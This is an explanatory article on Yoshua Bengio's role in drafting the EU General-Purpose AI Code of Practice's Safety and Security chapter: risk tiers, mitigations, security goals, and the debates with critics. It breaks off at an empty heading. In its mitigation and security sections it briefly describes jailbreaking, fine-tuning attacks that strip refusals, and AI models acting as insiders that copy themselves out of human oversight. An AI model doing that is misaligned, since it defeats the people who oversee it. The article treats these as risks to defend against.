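# Yoshua Bengio and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI: chairing the risk-mitigation group and defending the final text

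## What was Bengio appointed to do, and under what law?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for pioneering work in deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots. Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, which covers the steps a company takes to make a powerful model less dangerous and harder to steal. He and eight of the other experts wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to companies that develop the most advanced models. He defended the chapter against some of those companies, which found it too burdensome, and against some lawmakers and campaigners,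 who found it too weak.

### The duties in the AI Act

Much of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, that part has imposed duties on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

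Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained, tested and evaluated its model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

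Systemic risk, in the Act, is a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products that rest on the model. A model that made biological weapons much easier to build would be an example. For providers of such models, Article 55 of the AI Act adds four duties:

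- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

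### The compute threshold

A model's capabilities are hard to observe directly, so lawmakers chose a proxy that a company can calculate. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, and therefore as carrying systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications) in total. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six of these operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore be almost exactly at the threshold, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^25.

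The threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses none despite the computation used to train it. The Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users, the quality or size of its training data and its level of autonomy. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date.

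With a compute threshold, a company can tell in advance whether a planned model will cross it. But computation tracks capability only loosely, and as computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold, including models well behind the leaders. Bengio and the other drafters had no power over the threshold. They wrote rules for whichever companies the law and the Commission put in scope, and assumed there would be few.

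### Why the law needed a code

Article 55 does not specify which risks a company should test for, how large a risk has to be before the company should hold a model back, or which attackers "adequate" security has to keep out. In other fields, the EU often fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. But these standards take years to write, and the Article 55 duties would apply within a year.

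Article 56 of the AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating stopgap codes of practice. A code should identify the types of systemic risk and set out measures and procedures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules, so companies that disliked the drafts could not count on avoiding rules if the process failed.

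### What a signature changes

Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how a provider proves that it complies. Once the authorities have found the Code adequate, a signatory can rely on it. Under Article 55, a provider that doesn't sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code describes how this works in practice. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Non-signatories have to report their own measures and explain why these satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. They may also receive more requests for information and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate their models. The Code is therefore somewhat less voluntary than the word suggests,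 because it also serves as a benchmark for companies that refuse to sign it.

A signatory can also opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the easier route to compliance for the duties that chapter covers. It can withdraw from the code at any time. The AI Office also promised patience with signatories that needed time to put everything into practice, citing the cybersecurity measures as an example.

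A company that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Signing the Code brings no such presumption, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act".

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office advertised for participants and chairs on 30 July 2024, and applications closed on 25 August. On 30 September it named the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs and held the opening meeting online. According to the European Commission's notice, nearly 1,000 people attended from model providers, firms that build on their models, other industry, civil society and academia. The chairs led four working groups.

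| Group | Subject | Chair | Vice-chairs | Part of the final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert (co-chairs) | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard | Transparency chapter; Copyright chapter |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl | Safety and Security chapter |
| 3 | Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar | Safety and Security chapter |
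| 4 | Risk management and governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel | Safety and Security chapter |

Drafts came out in November 2024, on 19 December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. Each round went much like the second. Participants could comment on the December draft through an online survey, and the working groups met in the week of 13 January. A week later the chairs met member states' representatives and held workshops with the providers, an arrangement that critics of the Code later attacked. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, a plenary on 27 January summed up the round, and the chairs then rewrote the text. A consultation before the first draft received 427 submissions, the first draft received 354 and the second received 336.

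The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline and a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), published that day, the European Commission said it had "received" the Code from the experts and that it and the member states still had to endorse it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so on 1 August by finding the Code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties a year later for new models, and its power to enforce them for models already on the market begins in August 2027.

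### Bengio's mandate and its limits

The European AI Office described the job in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024). Working Group 3 was to identify and detail technical measures for mitigating systemic risks, "including cybersecurity protection for the general-purpose AI model and the physical infrastructure". A chair's main tasks were to synthesise participants' submissions, moderate the discussion and deliver a good text on time. The AI Office wanted people with relevant expertise, experience of running large consultations, and no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. It did not pay chairs, and it told them to expect weekly work with some intensive periods.

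The chairs had real discretion because they drafted the text. Close to a thousand participants with opposed interests were never going to agree on one, and under the call, the Code had to reflect their submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework", which left the chairs to decide how far was possible. But the AI Office chose the chairs and ran the process throughout, the AI Act fixed the duties and the threshold, and the Commission and member states judged the result. The drafters could only recommend measures beyond the text of the Code. They listed such recommendations to the Commission in the joint statement that came with the final chapter, which is reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

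In its notice on the appointments, the AI Office listed expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance as criteria for all thirteen. For Bengio, it cited his roles as professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and the deep-learning research for which he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. His prestige may also have mattered. A month before the appointments, an opinion article in Euronews (2024) argued that internationally renowned chairs would lend the Code legitimacy and make it easier for companies outside the EU to accept.

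Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI, backed by about 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, between the second and third drafts of the Code. Privitera, one of his two vice-chairs in Working Group 3, was the report's lead writer and ran the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin. The other, Rajkumar, was a doctoral researcher at Cambridge who had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute as a government adviser and had earlier worked at Mila. The working group's three leaders thus had ties that predated the Code, and all had worked on AI safety for or alongside governments. In June 2025, a month before the Code's final text came out, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that researches AI systems that are safe by design. A year later the European Commission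 named him to its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the AI Office on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The list of members on the Commission's website also includes Samwald, Anderljung and Castets-Renard from the drafting team.

In the week before the kick-off, three members of the European Parliament from different political groups, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked the Commission how it was selecting the chairs and how they could deliver an adequate Code in so little time. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, reported the questions on 24 September. Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, reported that the Commission had not replied by the day it announced the names. The three members' doubt about the timetable proved justified. Their questions are not evidence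 of opposition to Bengio, because they asked about procedure before the names were public.

Bengio's personal contribution is hard to identify from the published texts. In November 2024, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) still had a separate part on technical risk mitigation, with three measures covering mitigations, safety and security reports, and decisions about whether to develop and release a model, but all thirteen experts signed that draft. By March 2025, a single section of 16 commitments combined the work of Groups 2, 3 and 4. The final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), has nine names on its cover. Its rules are therefore joint work, and Bengio's own views have to come from what he said or wrote under his own name.

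## What did the mitigation rules ask of companies, and how did they change between drafts?

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter has to set its own limit in advance on how much risk it will accept from a model, test the model against that limit, add protections if the model comes too close, and explain all of this to the AI Office. Over eight months of drafting, Bengio and the other drafters tightened the rule on when a company may release a risky model and dropped a named security level that two drafts had made mandatory.

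### The Framework

The first thing a signatory writes is its Framework, which describes how it will handle systemic risk across all its models. Under Commitment 1 of the final text by Samwald and colleagues, the Framework has to cover:

- how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which protections each level of risk calls for;
- when the company expects to build a model that passes the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far;
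- who inside the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, has a say in its release decisions.

The AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold. The company then has four weeks to finish its Framework, and must in any case finish it at least two weeks before the model's release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the Framework. After release, it must review the Framework at least once a year, or sooner if something such as a serious incident suggests that the Framework no longer works.

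While a model is in training or use, the company runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as whenever training compute reaches a certain amount. It must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.1, a company sets the limit for each risk by defining risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability. At least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached, so that there is always a further level to watch for. Tiers are compulsory for a short list of risks that every signatory must assess, including biological weapons. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must also justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

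The company then has to leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some of what the model can do, attackers find ways around the protections, or the model becomes more capable after the tests, for instance when someone connects it to new tools. The chapter contains no figure for this margin.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to make them acceptable before continuing. That can mean holding the model back, restricting who may use it, or withdrawing it from the market. The company must also add protections and then repeat the whole assessment.

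### Safety mitigations

Commitment 5 has a single measure, which requires companies to implement appropriate safety mitigations. These must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the measure gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. In jailbreaking, a user writes prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to remove its refusals. Companies must also consider how they distribute the model, since a filter on their servers doesn't protect a model that people download and run themselves.

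The measure has eight examples of mitigations:

- cleaning the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model;
- training the model to refuse certain requests;
- opening access in stages, for instance to vetted users first;
- giving other organisations tools to reduce the risk;
- techniques that offer quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour;
- infrastructure for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), such as ways to identify them;
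- newer methods, such as stopping a model from undermining its other protections.

None of the eight is compulsory. The drafters explained in December 2024 that the field had few solutions known to work, and that a fixed list could become outdated or even do harm. In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, Bengio told an audience interested in AI security in February 2025 that researchers had made a lot of progress in evaluating models but had no very good answer for what to do once models had dangerous capabilities. A detailed list of required techniques would have implied more knowledge than Bengio thought anyone had.

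### Security mitigations

Commitment 6 requires companies to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, because a thief who copies the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) can run it without the company's filters and train away its refusals.

Under Measure 6.1, each company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to defend against. The goal must cover an outside group with no government backing, which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure already in place. It must also cover insiders, including spies who have taken a job at the company and AI models that try to copy themselves out. The company must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do.

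Appendix 4 has 25 security objectives, each with a default way to meet it. For example, a company should keep a register of every device that stores a model's parameters, encrypt the parameters, run background checks on staff who could reach them, and hire or assign people to try to break in. It can use a different method that achieves the same objective, and it can phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

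The security duties in Commitment 6 do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption makes sense as far as theft is concerned, because a thief would gain little from a model worse than one already available for free. The duties also end when the company publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them.

### The Model Report

Commitment 7 requires companies to write a Model Report for each model, although one report can cover several closely related models. Companies must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. They must also include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a description of the protections and their limits.

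The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, a company has to update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month. It also has to update the report whenever it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds.

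Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail. Requirements are also lighter for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", which can be one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the chapter came out. The company must know the reference model well, and the new model must not score higher than it on relevant benchmarks. A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluation or six-monthly updates.

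### An invented example: a model close to a biological risk tier

In this invented example, a company is about to release a model that it worries could help people without expert training make a biological weapon. Under its Framework, the company tests how well volunteers with basic biology training can plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Without the model, they score 20 out of 100 on average. The company has set its risk tier at an average of 50 with the model's help, with a safety margin of 10 points, so it will act once their average with the model reaches 40.

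To measure what the model can do, the company tests a version without refusals or filters and tries hard to draw out its full capabilities, because a determined attacker would do the same. It also has outside evaluators test the model. The volunteers now score 43, so the model is below the tier but within the margin.

**Decide.** Under the company's own rule, the risk is not acceptable without protections. It can't release the model as it stands.

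The company adds protections by training the model to refuse dangerous biology questions, filtering its answers, and reserving its advanced biology functions for vetted laboratories. It then repeats the test with volunteers who try to get around these protections. They score 26, so the model now adds 6 points instead of 23. The company's Framework allows release if the score under attack stays below 30, so the company judges the misuse risk acceptable.

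A stolen copy could still provide the full 23 points of help, so the company also has to show that its security will keep out the attackers named in its Security Goal.

In the Model Report, the company gives both scores, explains the margin and describes how the protections could fail. It might state that the justification would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way around the filter. If that happened two months after release, the company would have to reassess the model and update the report, and might have to restrict access in the meantime.

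### How the rules changed between drafts

| Version | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations | Decision to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Three broad kinds, in proportion to the risk | No level; the drafters ask which standards should apply | A cost-benefit analysis can justify going ahead |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Six examples for companies to consider | RAND Security Level 3, with lists of measures to include | The company must show that risk is below its own unacceptable level |
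| Third draft, March 2025 | Seven examples | At least Security Level 3 or equivalent, with measures as illustrations | The company compares the risk with its own criteria to inform the decision |
| Final text, July 2025 | Eight examples, with robustness to attack required | The company names the attackers; Appendix 4 has default measures | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |

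The rules on when a company could proceed with a model became stricter between drafts. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* let a company go ahead with a model that had failed the company's own conditions for release, provided it presented a cost-benefit analysis. This would have left a large loophole, because a company can nearly always argue that a commercially valuable model has large benefits. The second draft removed this option, and the final text did not restore it.

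The safety rules became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. The explicit requirement that mitigations withstand attack is an improvement, since a refusal protects nobody if any user can talk the model out of it. But the first draft also required companies to describe how they would reduce risk below the tolerable limit, and the March 2025 draft still required them to reduce it further "as appropriate", while the final Commitment 5 requires only that risks be acceptable.

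The drafters also dropped numerical targets. The second draft had proposed dozens, such as applying the security measures to 100% of the copies of a model's unreleased parameters. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had none. In its notes, the drafters said they had removed one target because companies could meet it without serving its purpose.

### What happened to RAND Security Level 3

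The security rules changed the most, and Bengio's own view is clearer on them than on the rest of the chapter. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale that rates a developer's security by how capable an attacker it can stop from stealing its model. In December 2024 the drafters chose Level 3, which they tied to insiders and to well-resourced attackers without government backing. They wrote that they expected feedback on the choice.

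Bengio told an audience in February that the group had asked developers to meet Level 3 security, a requirement he considered very important, and had received "some pushback". He said the group had not gone higher because Levels 4 and 5 would need new research, which he wanted governments to fund on a massive scale, and because it was perhaps too early to enforce them. He called Level 3 "for now, a good compromise", even though he thought security should be designed for the models of the next one to three years, which he expected to be much more capable.

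A month later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept Level 3 as the security goal but turned the specific measures into examples, so that companies could choose how to reach it. The drafters made this change in response to complaints, recorded in the draft's notes, that the measures were too prescriptive. The draft also required companies to work towards Level 4 if they foresaw attacks from the more capable class of attackers that corresponds to that level.

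The final text mostly reverses this arrangement. The specific measures are defaults again, and a company that departs from one has to justify its alternative in the Model Report. The final text also drops the requirement to reach Level 3 and the explicit step up to Level 4. RAND's report now appears only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that a company can compare its security with. The drafters explained their changes in notes to the earlier drafts, but the final chapter has no such notes and gives no reason for this reversal. Pressure from companies is a plausible explanation, given what Bengio said in February, but his talk doesn't establish it.

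Dropping the number weakened the chapter less than it might seem. Every company must still plan for skilled groups without state backing and for insiders, the attackers that the drafters had tied to Level 3. The 25 default measures are also firmer than the March examples. The main loss is a shared benchmark from outside the industry. The AI Office now has to judge each company's own goal, and a company that doesn't expect foreign intelligence services to target it can leave them out of that goal. The protection is also narrower, since the March draft covered valuable secrets such as training code and algorithmic insights, while the measures in Appendix 4 concentrate on the parameters.

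One of Bengio's concerns made it into the final text. In February he warned that AI systems could act as insider threats by copying themselves to places beyond human oversight. The drafters added AI models to the insider-threat measure in March and kept them in the final July text. The timing is consistent with Bengio having influenced the change but doesn't prove it, since the chapter is joint work.

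### How much was new

Much of the chapter resembles what leading companies already did. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens the Framework to the safety policies that some developers had already published, and the Model Report to model cards, which companies often release with a new model. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety and security measures with industry practice in more detail.

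Companies started from very different positions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares Measure 4.1 with developers' own policies. Of the eight developers it covers, it lists policies for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The Anthropic and OpenAI versions date from May and April 2025, before the final Code, so those two companies could write a Framework by adapting an existing document, while a developer without a policy would have to start from scratch.

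For companies that already had policies, the larger change was that the AI Office could hold them to their promises. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, but a signatory that changes its Framework has to record what it changed and why, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the new version.

### How much companies still decide for themselves

Companies still make most of the important judgements themselves. In the invented example, the company chose the test, the tier of 50, the margin of 10 and the limit of 30. A competitor could set its tier at 70 and release the same model without filters. It would have to justify that choice, but the chapter contains no number that would prove the choice wrong.

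In December 2024 the drafters wanted tiers to be "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. They removed this in March because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways. The March draft still contained two sample tiers, including one for a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, but the final chapter has none. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, later partly filled this gap with an example Framework for a hypothetical developer, but that document has no official status and leaves some sections as placeholders.

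This freedom makes sense because tests for dangerous capabilities change quickly, and a number fixed in 2025 could soon have become meaningless. But the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it loses money if it decides the risk is not. The chapter's main check on this conflict of interest is that the company must explain its reasoning in writing to the AI Office, which can question it. The company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. If it uses the 15-day extension, it must still send its justification promptly, but the detailed test results behind it may arrive three weeks after the public has started using the model.

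## How did Bengio defend the Code against its critics?

Bengio defended the Code only briefly in public. Apart from the February talk on security, his recorded statements from 2025 are remarks to reporters in February and May and three posts on the day the Code came out. Most of the detailed answers to critics came from the nine drafters jointly, from the Commission, or from the wording of the chapter.

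### Bengio's own statements

In mid-February 2025, companies and campaigners were arguing over the Code's second draft, and US Vice President JD Vance had just attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that Bengio expected heavy pressure as the Code neared its final form, amid a political push "to dilute or even eliminate the AI Act". Bengio rejected some of the criticism of the draft and said he wanted the Code to create a level playing field among providers and encourage innovation in AI safety. Safety testing takes time and money, so a company that does it can fall behind a rival that doesn't, unless both are required to test.

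By 14 May the Code was overdue, and the US government had sent the Commission a critical letter. According to Hersey (2025), in *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*, Bengio thought the drafters should treat the letter as helpful suggestions, not as an attempt to find fault. Bengio called the drafting process "exemplary" and said he was "very proud of what we have achieved".

On 10 July, in the first of his three posts, Bengio (2025) wrote that he had co-written the Safety and Security chapter and was proud of it. He described it as "an implementation tool" to help frontier companies comply with the AI Act "in a lean but effective way". "Lean" can be read as a reply to the companies, and "effective" as a reply to the people who feared a weak text, but he gave no argument for either word in the post.

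### The drafters' joint case

In the chairs' statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the nine drafters called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. Bengio shares responsibility for that claim, though his own post was more modest. The drafters also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", without listing them.

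Their best answer to complaints about the burden was that very few companies would bear it. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered. The extra cost is probably small for companies that can afford to train such models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said of the third draft that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a small fraction of the price of the computing needed to train any model above the threshold.

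This defence depends on the number of models above the threshold staying low. The drafters warned that hundreds could cross it within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the scope narrow.

### Duties beyond the AI Act

The most common industry complaint was that the Code created duties that lawmakers had never agreed to. The US government made the same complaint in its letter of late April, writing that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" (quoted in Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*). According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, the US wanted the Code to be more flexible, less prescriptive and more closely aligned with the Act, with stronger protection for trade secrets and a clearer relationship with copyright law.

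Bengio's description of the letter as helpful fits that list better than the rest of the letter, because a drafter can act on every item in the list. An unnamed source in Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) said the US had called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act unless it dealt with the American concerns. The drafters had no power to meet that political demand.

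On 18 July, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the Code. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code contained legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also warned that this "over-reach" would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

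Kaplan's charge is hard to test because he named no particular measure. Meta had also taken its position long before it saw the final text. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) dates its refusal to February, when the second draft was still under discussion. Bengio does not appear to have answered Meta publicly.

The American complaint is literally true, and it was bound to be, since a code exists to add what Article 55 leaves out. It makes more sense to ask whether each measure helps a company carry out one of that article's four duties. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is specific enough for this:

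- **Near misses.** The paper objects to reporting events that almost became serious incidents, because the Act covers only actual ones. In the final text, a company supplies data on near misses as part of its report on a serious incident, if they seem connected to it.
- **Early assessments.** The March draft required a detailed risk assessment of each model four weeks after the company notified the Commission, often before training had finished. The paper called this premature and misleading. The final text has no such assessment.
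- **Products built on the model.** The paper wanted companies to assess only the model, because other parts of the Act cover finished products. The drafters refused. Companies must still consider the tools and software that people may foreseeably connect to a model, and must monitor it inside their own products.

The drafters had good grounds for refusing the last request, since Article 55 covers risks from a model's use as well as its development. They gave industry much of what it wanted on the other two. They also stayed within the law even where that left a gap in safety. Henry Papadatos pointed out in AI Frontiers that the Code does not cover models a company uses only for its own research, because the Act regulates models on the EU market. He considered this a crucial gap in addressing the risk of losing control of a model.

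### Legal uncertainty

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is stronger than his complaint about scope. The chapter's main requirements depend on words such as "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can't be sure in advance that the AI Office will agree with its judgement about what is appropriate.

Even well-informed supporters of the Code, such as Papadatos and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrongly claimed that signatories would gain a "presumption of conformity" with the law.

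But a company that refuses to sign still has to comply with Article 55, which is vaguer than the Code. The complaint also conflicts with the industry's other main request, shared by the US government, for a less prescriptive text. Less prescriptive rules usually leave more room for dispute about what they require. The drafters mostly chose flexibility, which left some uncertainty.

### Compulsory outside evaluation

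The best legal argument against the chapter concerns the March draft's requirement that companies have independent experts evaluate their models. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argues that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and cites Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It adds that few people are qualified to run such evaluations and that there are no accepted standards for judging evaluators.

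It proposed that the Code merely encourage outside evaluation, and only when the model posed more risk than existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to test it, and qualified evaluators were available.

The drafters kept the requirement but included versions of two of these conditions. One exempts models that are no riskier than a safe reference model. The other, in Appendix 3.5, lets a company go without an outside evaluator if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

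They did not accept in-house expertise as a reason to skip outside testing. I think they were right to hold firm, because a company's own experts may be excellent and still work for an employer that wants to release the model.

Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

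The drafters gave this answer jointly, in the text. Bengio does not appear to have defended the requirement separately. Its legal basis is still debatable, since the Act doesn't expressly require outside testing, but a company that objects can decline to sign and show the AI Office that its own tests are good enough.

### The call for a two-year delay

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, 46 executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI. They came from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. Silicon Canals reported that they wanted a "clock-stop" until standards and practical guidance were in place.

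The executives had a fair point about timing, since the Code was late and the duties were about to begin. But they could not have been objecting to the final text, which had not yet been published. Most of the companies named use AI models but, unlike Mistral, do not develop frontier ones, so the Safety and Security chapter would give them no direct duties.

The Commission declined to offer a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. No public reply from Bengio is on record, and the chairs' statement doesn't mention the proposal.

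### Fundamental rights and democracy

Lawmakers attacked the Code from the other side. On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft, a group who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, in a letter that Fortune published. The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, and Voss, Hahn and van Sparrentak, who had questioned the selection of the chairs six months earlier. They wrote that the draft made assessing and mitigating risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", which they called "dangerous, undemocratic".

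The treatment of these risks had changed considerably:

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Threats to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Companies must treat it as a systemic risk | Companies must treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk |
| Second draft | Companies must treat it as a systemic risk | Companies must treat large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, as a systemic risk |
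| Third draft | "For potential consideration" | Harmful manipulation is compulsory; other threats are "for potential consideration" |
| Final text | Companies must consider whether it is a systemic risk | Harmful manipulation is compulsory; companies must consider whether other threats are systemic risks |

The lawmakers overstated their case slightly, because harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list. Otherwise they read the draft correctly, since its summary of changes described the additional risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate".

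The legal dispute is over how to apply one condition in the Act's definition of systemic risk, that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The lawmakers argued that capabilities determine only which models the rules cover, and that providers of those models must assess all the harms in the definition. The drafters also applied the condition to each risk. On their reading, biased hiring advice might not count as a systemic risk, because a small model can give it as easily as a large one.

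Appendix 1.4 of the final text lists four risks that every signatory must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.1, the company must also list other risks its model could pose under any heading in the Act's definition, drawing on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to democratic processes. It then examines the nature and causes of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. It must analyse those and judge whether they are acceptable, as it must for the compulsory four.

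This gives the lawmakers part of what they wanted. A company can no longer ignore discrimination, and it must explain its reasoning to the AI Office in the Model Report. But the drafters did not put discrimination back on the compulsory list, and they kept the capability test. A company could therefore follow every step, conclude that its model's biases are no different from those of weaker models, and do nothing more about them under this chapter.

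Fortune reported a reply from only one drafter, Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance. She said the drafters looked forward to further discussion as they prepared the final version. Bengio does not appear to have replied to the letter.

The lawmakers had mixed views of the Code. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Benifei said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that he and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the Code as a "compromise" and a "first level of protection". But both also joined other members in complaining about late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment and mitigation.

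### Privileged access for large companies

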